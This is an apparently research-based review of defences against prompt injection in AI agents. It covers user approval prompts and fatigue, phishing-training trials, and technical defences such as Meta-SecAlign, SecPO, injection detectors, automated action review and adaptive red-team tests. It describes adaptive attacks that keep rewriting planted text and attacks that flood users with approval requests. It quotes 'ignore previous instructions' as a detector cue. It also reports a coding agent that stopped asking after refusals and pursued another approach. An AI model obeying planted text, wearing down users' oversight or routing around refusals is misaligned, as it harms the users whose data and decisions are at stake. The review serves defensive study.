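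The most obvious difference is that bad requests were far more common in Yan's study, where they made up 7 of 18 prompts. Anthropic's testers saw only one in a session that could run past 50 prompts. People are more likely to miss targets when they are rare. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails to handle, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people searching images can miss 40% or more of the targets when targets appear in 10% of the images or fewer.

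A run of good results may have the same effect on people who work with agents. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In their experiment, 36 people supervised a coding agent. Participants readily identified faults that made a check fail. They often missed faults that didn't, yet remained confident. A successful injection may not produce an error message either.

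But rarity doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because people refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even at the start of Anthropic's sessions, before they had seen a long run of harmless prompts. Some testers may have already picked up the habit of clicking "approve" in their own work, so rarity could still have a larger effect than this result suggests.

In Yan's groups, automated review meant that 70% of the prompts concerned overreaching actions, compared with 39% when people had to approve every action, yet people refused no more of these actions. This is compatible with Sawyer and Hancock's finding that accuracy fell most steeply as attacks became very rare. It suggests that once bad requests are common, making them more common won't do much to help people refuse them.

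Hossain and colleagues found that people can also do badly when unsafe requests are common. They asked 80 volunteers to answer 12 approval requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt containing only a short description, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With more information they approved far fewer, although the share of unsafe requests stayed the same. Some of these requests were harder to judge than Yan's because the danger lay in earlier steps.

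Wording probably also contributed to the gap. Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Read your private messages", which anyone can compare with a request for help with a trip. Anthropic's testers saw commands, and people can recognize even an obviously dangerous command only if they read it and know what it does.

The participants also had different tasks. Yan told people to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", so they only had to answer prompts, while for the coding testers the prompts interrupted their work. Yan's preliminary questions may also have served as a short lesson. One asked whether the assistant should buy an optional add-on or pass that the user hadn't requested, which closely matches the lounge pass.

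None of these approval experiments changed only the frequency of bad requests or only the wording, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes to the gap. Most of these conditions in everyday use resemble those in Anthropic's study. People use agents to get something done, and injections are rarer than one prompt in fifty. The 60% is therefore a better estimate of how many attacks people can stop when they are paying attention than of how many they would stop at home.

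### What prompts leave out

Software practitioners describe much the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so practitioners may be less careful than they say.

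Many practitioners use a few cues to decide which requests to read closely. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if dangerous requests look different from routine ones.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, and a few cases involved both problems. People mostly report what goes wrong, so these numbers can't show how often approval prompts fail, but they are better evidence of how prompts fail.

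For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py", a routine step when installing software, shows the script's name but not its contents, and approving it lets any code inside run. In another case, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense line of shell code and offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command for editing files. A user who accepted that offer to save time would have given up the chance to review later edits made with the same command.

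Hossain and colleagues measured how much better prompts could help. Each version in the table went to 20 people.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
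| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in plain words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but after adjustment the difference from the log was too uncertain to rule out no effect. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 out of 30 requests with either version.

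The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. Anthropic writes that developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes, and few people would keep that up. More informative prompts are therefore practical only if the agent asks less often.

Refusing a request may not stop what the user objected to, either. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Most prompts let a user reject one action, but not the whole approach behind it.

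### What teaching could change and what needs better design

A lesson could teach users to check whether they asked for what the agent wants to do. Most people can say whether they asked for their bank transactions to be read, even though few can judge a shell command. Yan's participants did fairly well on that kind of question without formal training. The lesson could also explain that "ask me first" postpones a decision without blocking anything, and that "never" is the better choice for anything the agent doesn't need. It could warn users that "always allow" may cover much more than the current action.

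Teaching is less likely to keep people alert through hundreds of harmless prompts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and US airport screeners also miss more targets when these are rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals fail to detect rare fake IDs, and that its data don't support feedback as a remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which researchers tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets in images. The only one that worked was mixing in short periods when targets were common and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. Simulated attacks might work in a similar way for approval prompts, though looking for an object in a picture is quite different from judging an agent's request.

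Attackers could also exploit fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear users down with approval requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. A user who knows about such attacks might be suspicious of a sudden flood of requests, but still wouldn't know what a misleading summary left out.

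Only the product's maker can change what a prompt shows, how often it appears and which answers it offers. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that let people limit a permission, for example to one folder or one recipient. With these prompts, the 16 participants chose limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones with the usual prompts. The study was small and didn't measure whether people stopped an attack, but it suggests that some people grant broad access because the prompt doesn't offer anything narrower.

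Makers can also reduce how much depends on the user's answers. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user has reviewed them at the end of the task. The user answers fewer prompts, can see which files actually changed and can discard the changes. Discarding changes can't undo a leak once an attacker has read a secret such as a password, so the system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files and names the file in the prompt.

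## Trials of security training

The large field trials of security training have focused on phishing emails. In the largest randomized trial, lessons reduced clicks on simulated phishing emails by less than two percentage points. No published trial seems to have taught ordinary users about prompt injection and then measured what they did. To judge whether such lessons would work, we have to start from the phishing trials and consider how using an AI assistant differs from using email.

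### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial of embedded training among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare provider. Each month for eight months in 2023, every employee received one of ten simulated phishing emails. Clicking its link counted as a failure.

UC San Diego Health randomly divided the employees into five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. People in the other four groups who clicked saw a lesson, which was either a page of text or an interactive exercise. The lesson covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for.

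On average, the trained groups had a failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. While 1.8% of people clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, 30.8% clicked on one about a new vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to the vacation email, which 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group clicked on. It seemed to help more with a message about a problem with the user's account, which 3.4% of the control group and about 1% of each trained group clicked on.

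Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, and an attacker may need only one click.

The benefit was small partly because few people studied the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The design also gives no lesson that month to people who don't click, though most of them will eventually click on something.

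People who had completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than people in the same groups who hadn't. This could be self-selection, since careful people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to avoid suspicious links. Ho and colleagues think the lesson probably helped, because people who finished a page of text showed no advantage. However, finishing the text only required clicking a button, while finishing the interactive lesson required answering every question, so the people who finished the interactive lesson may have been more careful to begin with.

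### Lessons compared with reminders

An earlier trial found that training could do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied more than 14,000 employees of a large company over 15 months. Each person received up to eight simulated phishing emails, and half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. In the half with training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half.

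A questionnaire suggested a possible reason. Of those who remembered seeing the training page, 43% said it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. Warnings similarly reassured some participants in the HAT-Lab experiment.

Warnings on the emails themselves worked much better than the training page. Employees clicked 3,964 times when the emails had no warning, 1,427 times when they had a short warning that the email looked suspicious, and 1,289 times when they had a longer warning that included reasons. The two kinds of warning didn't differ significantly. But the company put these warnings only on its own simulated emails, so employees may have learned that a warning always meant a fake. A real filter would also flag some genuine messages, which would make its warnings easier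 to ignore.

In a second trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from a lesson's content or only from the reminder that phishing exists. They sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks and recorded who clicked and who then entered login details on the fake website. Of those who entered their details, some saw a lesson immediately, some received an email about it the next morning, and the control group never learned that they had failed. The table covers only people who entered their details at least once.

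| What happened after a failure | People | Clicked on all three emails | Entered details all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Lesson | 151 | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| Email the next morning | 136 | 6.6% | 1.5% |

The email did about as well as the lesson at stopping people from entering their details again, and better at stopping repeated clicks. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the content. But the emails also went to the employee's manager and warned that another failure would lead to compulsory training, so embarrassment or the wish to avoid a course could explain some of the effect. The groups were also small, so 7.9% of the control group is ten people and 0.7% of the lesson group is one.

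Still, the trial gives little reason to think employees needed the information. In interviews, even people who had failed at least two of the three tests said the lesson contained nothing new or useful. They knew what phishing was but had not been paying attention when they were tested.

Prompt injection may be different in this respect. In the German survey, only a minority knew that invisible instructions in a document can mislead an AI system, so a first lesson would give people more new information. The phishing trials may therefore underestimate the benefit of teaching people about prompt injection, at least for decisions that depend on knowledge, such as which accounts to connect. They are probably a better guide to the effect of training on approval prompts, where people also have to keep paying attention.

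### Lesson designs that helped or backfired

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) compared lessons using a university's records from 2016 to 2020. The records cover 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 staff and faculty members. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so there was no untrained group. The researchers instead estimated the combined effect of a click and the lesson that followed on a person's chance of clicking on the next email.

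They found that it raised that chance by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The range is wide because some people click more than others regardless of what happens to them, and the estimate depends on how fully the analysis accounts for this. These lasting differences explained most of the repeated clicking.

The design of the lesson seemed to matter. When the page had none of the features the researchers examined, a click raised the chance of another click by 6.2 points. When the page appealed to the reader's emotions or explained the mental shortcut behind the mistake, the increase was 1.3 points. Adding an explicit request to report suspicious emails reduced it to 0.1 points. But showing the email again with its warning signs marked, a common way to teach people about phishing, made repeated clicking slightly more likely.

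These results are useful hints, but the designs were not assigned at random. Each of the 17 campaigns had one email and one lesson page, so a page's apparent success could be due to the email that came before it. The emotional pages only followed emails that played on curiosity, and people were less likely to repeat that kind of mistake anyway.

The records also show that the learning can be narrow. An earlier click raised the chance of another by 4.1 percentage points if the next email used none of the same tricks, such as urgency or a financial offer, and by 11.1 points if it used exactly the same ones. A lesson about a trick should help most when that trick is used again, so this result is discouraging for anyone hoping that phishing lessons will protect people against a different kind of attack.

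### A study that reports a 52% fall

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a much larger benefit. They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group throughout 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of simulated emails that fooled recipients fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, a reduction the researchers put at 52%.

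The study had no untrained control group. The researchers randomly divided employees into 30 groups, partly to stop colleagues from warning each other, but every group received the training. The only baseline month was January. The emails also varied over the year, with success rates from zero to 36%, so a fall of about four percentage points could simply mean that the later emails were less convincing.

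Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who failed once didn't fail again, and credit the immediate feedback. But in the control group of the 2024 trial by Lain and colleagues, more than two-thirds of those who failed once didn't fail again either, even though nobody had told them about their mistake. The control group received only three emails, so people had fewer chances to repeat the mistake, but the comparison shows that the 70% by itself is weak evidence that the feedback worked.

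The study also found that during hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of the failures, which suggests that months of training may have helped their colleagues. However, newcomers also know less about what a normal company email looks like, and these newcomers had already passed an introductory security course.

The compulsory lessons might explain part of the difference from the other studies, since most people at UC San Diego Health closed their lessons within seconds. But Lain and colleagues found no significant improvement among people who had to take a course after failing two tests.

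### Lessons about AI

Far fewer trials have taught people about the risks of AI, and they mostly measure quiz answers. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) tested a three-minute lesson in a trial with 151 people in the US. The lesson taught a random half to think for themselves before relying on AI and to check important information with an independent source. The others had an equally long lesson about protecting their devices and accounts. Both groups then answered the same 18 questions.

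The first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.52, meaning the gap was about half the typical spread in people's scores. Researchers usually call this a medium effect, and it is a good result for three minutes of teaching. But participants took the quiz straight after the lesson and only said what they would do, so the results don't show whether they would do it weeks later when they had work to finish. Another limitation is that Aydin designed the method being tested.

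The questions covered topics such as doubtful news, suspicious emails and workplace ethics, not text planted for an assistant, but some of the skills would still be useful against it. When participants compared a claim with a picture of its source, those who had taken the AI lesson got 54.4% right, compared with 43.4% of the others. Checking an assistant's summary against the original document takes the same skill. The lesson made less difference when participants saw only the claim. Those who had taken it got 62.0% right and the others 57.8%, and that gap could be due to chance.

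One question described a chief executive asking for gift cards from a Gmail address. The right answer was to check with the executive in person or through official channels, and 80.3% of the first group chose it, compared with 65.3% of the second. Both groups had learned about phishing, but the first had learned to confirm requests through a different channel and the second had learned a list of warning signs. This fits the university records, in which marking the warning signs backfired slightly and asking people to report emails seemed to help. People may find it easier to remember one action than several warning signs, though the quiz partly tested whether they remembered an instruction they had just read.

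In *TrainShield*, Pizzenti, Verna and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that interrupts people when they open a suspicious page or try to submit something like a credit card number, including to a chatbot. It shows them a short quiz and explanation written by a language model. Eighteen people tried it for about two weeks. They rated it 4.22 out of 5 for making them more aware of risks and 4.17 for being better than traditional training.

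These ratings show that the testers liked the idea, but not that they behaved more safely. The researchers had no comparison group and recruited the testers from a company and a university computer science department. Some testers couldn't see what a quiz had to do with the action that the extension had blocked. The researchers also accepted false alarms as chances to teach, but these could become tiresome over months of use. The extension doesn't cover prompt injection, but the same approach might work when a user connects an email account to an assistant.

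Other recent studies also rely on tests given right after training. For example, *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) compared two kinds of phishing training against no training among 51 students, who answered 25 questions after half an hour of learning.

### The nearest evidence on prompt injection

The closest thing to a trial of prompt injection training comes from an online game, Tensor Trust. Each player protects an imaginary bank account by writing instructions for a language model, and tries to break into other players' accounts by sending the model text that overrides their instructions. Players can read every attack on their own account, including the successful ones. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from 2023 and 2024 to find out what players did next.

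Many victims improved their defences after a break-in. When they returned to the game within a week, they changed their instructions in 78% of cases. Afterwards, attacks similar to the successful one worked 24.5 percentage points less often against that player, relative to other players. This is a large improvement, and it was measured from what people did rather than what they said they would do.

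However, nobody withheld the attacks from a random group of players, so the records don't show how the same players would have done without seeing them. The players were also enthusiasts who chose to spend their time on prompt injection. Above all, they were learning to write a model's instructions, which is normally the developer's job. Someone who uses a finished assistant to read email can't rewrite its system prompt, and usually doesn't see the attack.

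The game also points to a risk in teaching with real attacks. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defences, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they hadn't received. Most of this reuse came from people who were already attacking others, and the game rewarded them for it, so a lesson at work is unlikely to turn many employees into attackers. Still, Chen and colleagues suggest describing an attack's technique without giving its full text, which would probably be enough for ordinary users too.

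Li and colleagues, who ran HAT-Lab, recommend a "security flight simulator" in which people can practise with attacks. They base this recommendation on what participants said they intended to do. Anthropic's study of coding testers shows how a proper trial could work. Researchers could plant a dangerous command, give a lesson to a random half of the people who approve it, and then show everyone who approved it another dangerous command several weeks later.

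Most people in such a trial would qualify for the lesson, because most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. That would avoid a weakness of embedded phishing training. At UC San Diego Health, about 10% of employees fell for a typical simulated email, so few had a lesson in any one month. The researchers would also have to count how many safe requests people refused, because a lesson that makes people refuse everything would make the agent useless.

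### Which phishing habits carry over

Phishing lessons teach several different habits, and some are much more useful with an AI assistant than others.

| Habit from phishing lessons | Use against prompt injection |
|---|---|
| Confirming a payment or change of details through a known phone number | Helps when the assistant passes on a false request for the user to carry out |
| Comparing a claim with its source | Helps when planted text has changed the assistant's answer and the source is genuine |
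| Reporting anything suspicious | Helps protect others, if the user notices something |
| Looking for odd addresses, spelling mistakes or urgent language | Little help when the text is invisible or only the assistant reads the message |
| Not clicking on links or opening attachments | Doesn't stop the assistant from reading the message or opening the link itself |

Confirming a request through another channel carries over best because it doesn't depend on detecting the attack. But it has no effect if the agent makes the payment without asking the user.

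Employee reporting has worked well against phishing emails. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, employees kept reporting suspicious messages throughout, and about 10% of the reports of a simulated email arrived within five minutes. Their reports also uncovered real phishing campaigns. Thousands of employees may receive the same phishing email, and one person who notices it can warn the rest. But if an injection leaves no trace in the assistant's answers, it could manipulate every employee's assistant without anyone noticing something to report.

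The last two habits in the table can also mislead people. Someone who has learned that an email is harmless unless they click on something may see no danger in letting an assistant read the whole inbox. The assistant's summary of a message may leave out spelling mistakes and strange addresses, which makes the request look genuine.

A lesson on prompt injection would therefore need to correct some phishing advice as well as add to it. It could explain that an AI assistant may act on a message the user never opens, and that its summary is only as trustworthy as the material it has read.

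### How quickly learning fades

What people learn about phishing seems to fade within months. Ho and colleagues review earlier studies in which quiz scores rose after training but fell back to their old level after four to five months. In one study, the improvement disappeared after a month. Lain and colleagues (2024) cite research finding that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts 10 to 30 days, and they timed their own emails to arrive while the effect might still be present. Their results therefore can't show whether either the lesson or the next-morning email had a lasting benefit.

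Employees of UC San Diego Health also had to take a security course every year, much of it about phishing. If the course had worked and then slowly worn off, people who had just finished it should have clicked less often than people who had last taken it more than a year earlier. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between the time since the course and how often people clicked. Either the course's effect disappeared within weeks or it had very little effect to begin with.

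Nobody has measured how quickly people forget lessons about prompt injection. These lessons might fade faster than phishing lessons, because people see phishing emails fairly often but may go months without noticing an injection. The lessons could also go out of date as products change. A user who has learned where an assistant shows its approval prompts may find that the next version has replaced most of them with automated review.

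But some protection doesn't depend on memory. A user who disconnects their email from an assistant is protected from attacks through that connection until they reconnect it, even if they forget why they disconnected it. The same is true of setting up a separate browser for an agent, as long as they don't log in to anything there. Approval prompts, however, require attention in every session. A lesson could therefore have people change their settings before it ends, and a trial could check months later how many had kept the changes.

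## Tests of technical defences

AI companies can build protection into a product so users don't have to learn or remember anything. In tests with a fixed set of attacks, the best of these defences stop nearly every prompt injection. Most do much worse against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker keeps rewriting the planted text until it works. One experimental design stopped every attack its developers tried, but its agent completed only about half to two-thirds as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one.

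In the overnight email example, a detector would screen the message before the agent read it, and training would make the model less likely to obey the planted text. Automated review would check the outgoing email before the agent sent it. A restricted agent would have no access to the bank statements, or no way to send them. Companies usually combine several defences. OpenAI lists training, automated monitoring, link checks and sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of a computer.

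### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. The software puts untrusted text, such as a web page, in its own labelled part of the prompt. The researchers take a simple exercise, such as writing a recipe for the dish named in that part, and add an unrelated question about the history of yoga to the same part. The good answer is the recipe, and the bad answer is about yoga. The original model writes both by answering each request separately, so nobody has to prepare answers by hand.

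Training makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely by minimising this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β · log [π(good | *x*) / π₀(good | *x*)] − β · log [π(bad | *x*) / π₀(bad | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the exercise with the stray question in it. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the original model's probability of giving it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. Comparing the two models keeps the one in training from changing so much that it performs worse.

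The position of the stray question mattered a great deal. An earlier method, SecAlign, always put the question at the end, and a large model trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it came from the user. When a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, the model returned nothing. Putting about half of the stray questions at the start raised the share of ordinary agent tasks it completed from 15.5% to 84.5%.

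With both changes, the method worked well against fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools, the attack success rate for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Its scores on eight tests of usefulness fell by at most 2.7 percentage points, and the trained model costs no more to run. But in a different test, where an attacker used the model's internal workings to search for effective wording, attacks still succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% against the untrained model. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection "is not solved".

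In *SecPO*, a later project with the same lead author, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) identify two weaknesses in this method. One is the comparison with the original model, which is easily manipulated by planted text. The comparison keeps the new model close to the original's response to *x*, and so preserves some of the original's insecurity. A perfectly secure model would respond to the text with the stray question exactly as the original responds to the text without it. SecPO therefore uses the clean text in the two π₀ terms and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

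The other weakness is that the model is trained only on crude attacks. SecPO adds adversarial training, which uses attacks designed to beat the model. For each training example, an attacking model writes eight versions of the planted text, the model in training responds to each, and a third model scores how far each response obeyed the planted text. The attacking model then uses the scores to write eight more. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the training uses the most effective version.

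This took 18 hours on 16 powerful graphics processors for a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers saved the attacks and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in 7 hours on eight processors. The larger model remained about as useful as before. Only a company that develops a model, or someone who runs their own copy, can use this defence.

### Why adaptive attacks succeed more often

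Results for the Qwen model show how misleading a fixed test can be. Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 26.9% to 2.2%. When the attacker could try up to 800 versions of each attack, Meta-SecAlign reduced the rate only from 81.3% to 78.8%. SecPO with adversarial training reduced it to 8.8%, or seven cases, though this adaptive test used only 80.

A second test shows the same pattern with commercial models. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team based at Perplexity and two universities, collected injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites over about a year. They first tried each injection unchanged. If it failed, one model analysed the agent's behaviour to find out why, and another rewrote the text. They then reset the test and tried again, up to 64 times for each task.

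| Model and defence | Test | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tasks where an adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no defence | AgentDojo | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO and adversarial training | AgentDojo | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | BrowseSafe++ | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | BrowseSafe++ | 0.5% | 65.2% |
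| Gemini 3.1 Pro | BrowseSafe++ | 2.9% | 92.9% |

Fixed and adaptive tests give different results partly because they measure different things. A fixed test measures how often attacks work on average, while an adaptive test measures whether any of many attempts works. In an adaptive test, the attacker also learns from each failure. The attacks in a fixed test often resemble those used in training, so a model can do well by recognising familiar wording.

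The adaptive tests give the attacker an advantage, because they can see how the agent responded and start again from the same point. Somebody who plants text on a website doesn't find out why a stranger's assistant ignored it, though they can often practise on their own copy of the product first. The fixed rates are therefore a better guide to the crude injections that make up most planted text on the web, while the adaptive rates are a better guide to attacks by a skilled criminal who targets a particular product.

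The success rate also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Adaptive attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.6% of tasks when the attacker only wanted to change the answer, but on 7.9% when the attacker needed the agent to change something else, such as a file or a message. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. Users of these models are therefore more likely to receive a manipulated answer than to have their agent take an unwanted action.

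### Detectors that screen incoming text

A detector is a separate program that reads each page or email and decides whether it contains an injection. It can be a general model instructed to look for injections or a small model trained only for this job. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, and compared it with general models on 18,350 pages. Half contained an injection, and the other half were the same pages without it. The table shows results for pages in HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. The share of attacks detected is calculated from the published accuracy.

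| Detector | Pages with an injection that it flagged | Harmless pages that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |

Most of the general models detected nearly every injection but also flagged many harmless pages. Opus 5.5 raised few false alarms but missed one injection in five. The small detector did well on both measures and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

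The test probably overstates how well all of the detectors perform, because an injection from a real website entered the collection only if large models had recognised it in at least four of six votes. Attacks that such models tend to miss are therefore underrepresented. BrowseSafe-Guard had a further advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection.

Detectors do much worse on attacks that mislead the agent about its situation without giving an explicit instruction. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on attacks against web agents. The best text detector asks GPT-4o, an older model, whether a passage contains malicious instructions. It caught 92% of one kind of planted web text when the text included an explicit instruction and none when it didn't. When the researchers rewrote the planted text in another set of attacks to remove explicit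 instructions while keeping its purpose, the same detector's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%.

Another method is to ask a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text being checked. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has presumably followed an instruction in the text. This method caught none of the attacks it was tested on.

Using several kinds of detector helps to some extent. GPT-4o recognised 75% of malicious pop-ups from a screenshot, whereas the text detectors caught almost none. But every additional detector produces its own false alarms.

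A model can also follow an injection that it is able to recognise as an attack. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, 15 models carried out tasks on pages and separately classified the same pages. When classifying, they flagged 74% of the injections that they followed during the tasks. Asking a model to check a page before it starts a task could therefore stop many attacks it would otherwise follow, but the check would also flag many harmless pages.

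### Why detectors raise false alarms

A detector learns whatever distinguishes attacks from harmless text in its training examples. If most of the attacks contain "ignore previous instructions" and the harmless examples don't, the detector can score well by looking for that phrase. It may then flag a tutorial about prompt injection and miss an attack with different wording.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such shortcuts using only harmless text. They gave models two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. A Llama model trained with StruQ, an older defence, refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. A Mistral model trained with SecAlign refused 1.1% and 89.6%. Since all the questions were harmless, the models must have been reacting to where a question appeared. This fits the finding that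 SecAlign taught a model to ignore the last instruction. Li and colleagues didn't report results for Meta-SecAlign, which varies the position.

The researchers also tested harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "override". LakeraGuard, a commercial detector, flagged 58.5% of these prompts but only 9.1% of a set of ordinary ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the words, but the two sets contained different prompts. Removing the words from the same prompts is a better test, and it reduced LakeraGuard's rate only to 47.7%, so something else about the prompts caused most of the false alarms. The words mattered more for ProtectAI's detector, whose rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8% without them.

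BrowseSafe-Guard's training makes such shortcuts less useful by including each page with and without an injection, so the detector can't tell the two versions apart by topic or layout. The detector also learns to give the version with the injection a higher score. But the method can't remove every shortcut, since the injections may share certain phrases.

Even a low rate of false alarms can cause trouble because planted text is so rare. Khodayari and Acharya found it on about eight pages in a million. If an assistant using BrowseSafe-Guard opened a million such pages, the detector would flag about eight real injections and 13,500 harmless pages. The false alarm rate could be different on ordinary pages, because the harmless pages in the test were rewritten from pages that had contained an injection. But it would have to be about 1,700 times lower for half of the alarms to be real.

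False alarms also add up when a detector checks a page in pieces. Liu and colleagues combined several detectors, which together wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. Each page had 6.7 such items on average. If the errors were independent, a page would have about a 15.5% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717).

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the product does next. A browser that blocked every flagged page would be very annoying to use. Claude Code's automated review adds a warning to flagged text before the model reads it, and the work continues. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but the defence still relies on the model to heed the warning.

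### Automated review of proposed actions

Automated review checks what the agent is about to do, so it doesn't have to recognise the planted text. In Claude Code, it blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own environment. It checks whether the action fits the user's request and, for some actions, where the data would go. For example, uploading code to a public site could be a leak, while uploading it to a team's private store may be routine.

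When the review blocks an action, Claude finds a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user for approval, so too many false alarms would bring back approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a blocked action. The company presents this as evidence that the review is useful, but it doesn't say how many of the blocked actions were dangerous. Each check also uses some extra computing, but Anthropic no longer charges most of its subscribers for it.

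Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the review by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the review, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Among these unseen attacks, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%.

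Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test whether prompt injections could get past automated review. The July 2026 evaluation used 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm in real use, for example by stealing private data or money.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
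| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Automated review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Claude results are much weaker evidence about review, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. If the average of 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. That leaves little for review to prevent, and a drop from two to zero could easily be chance.

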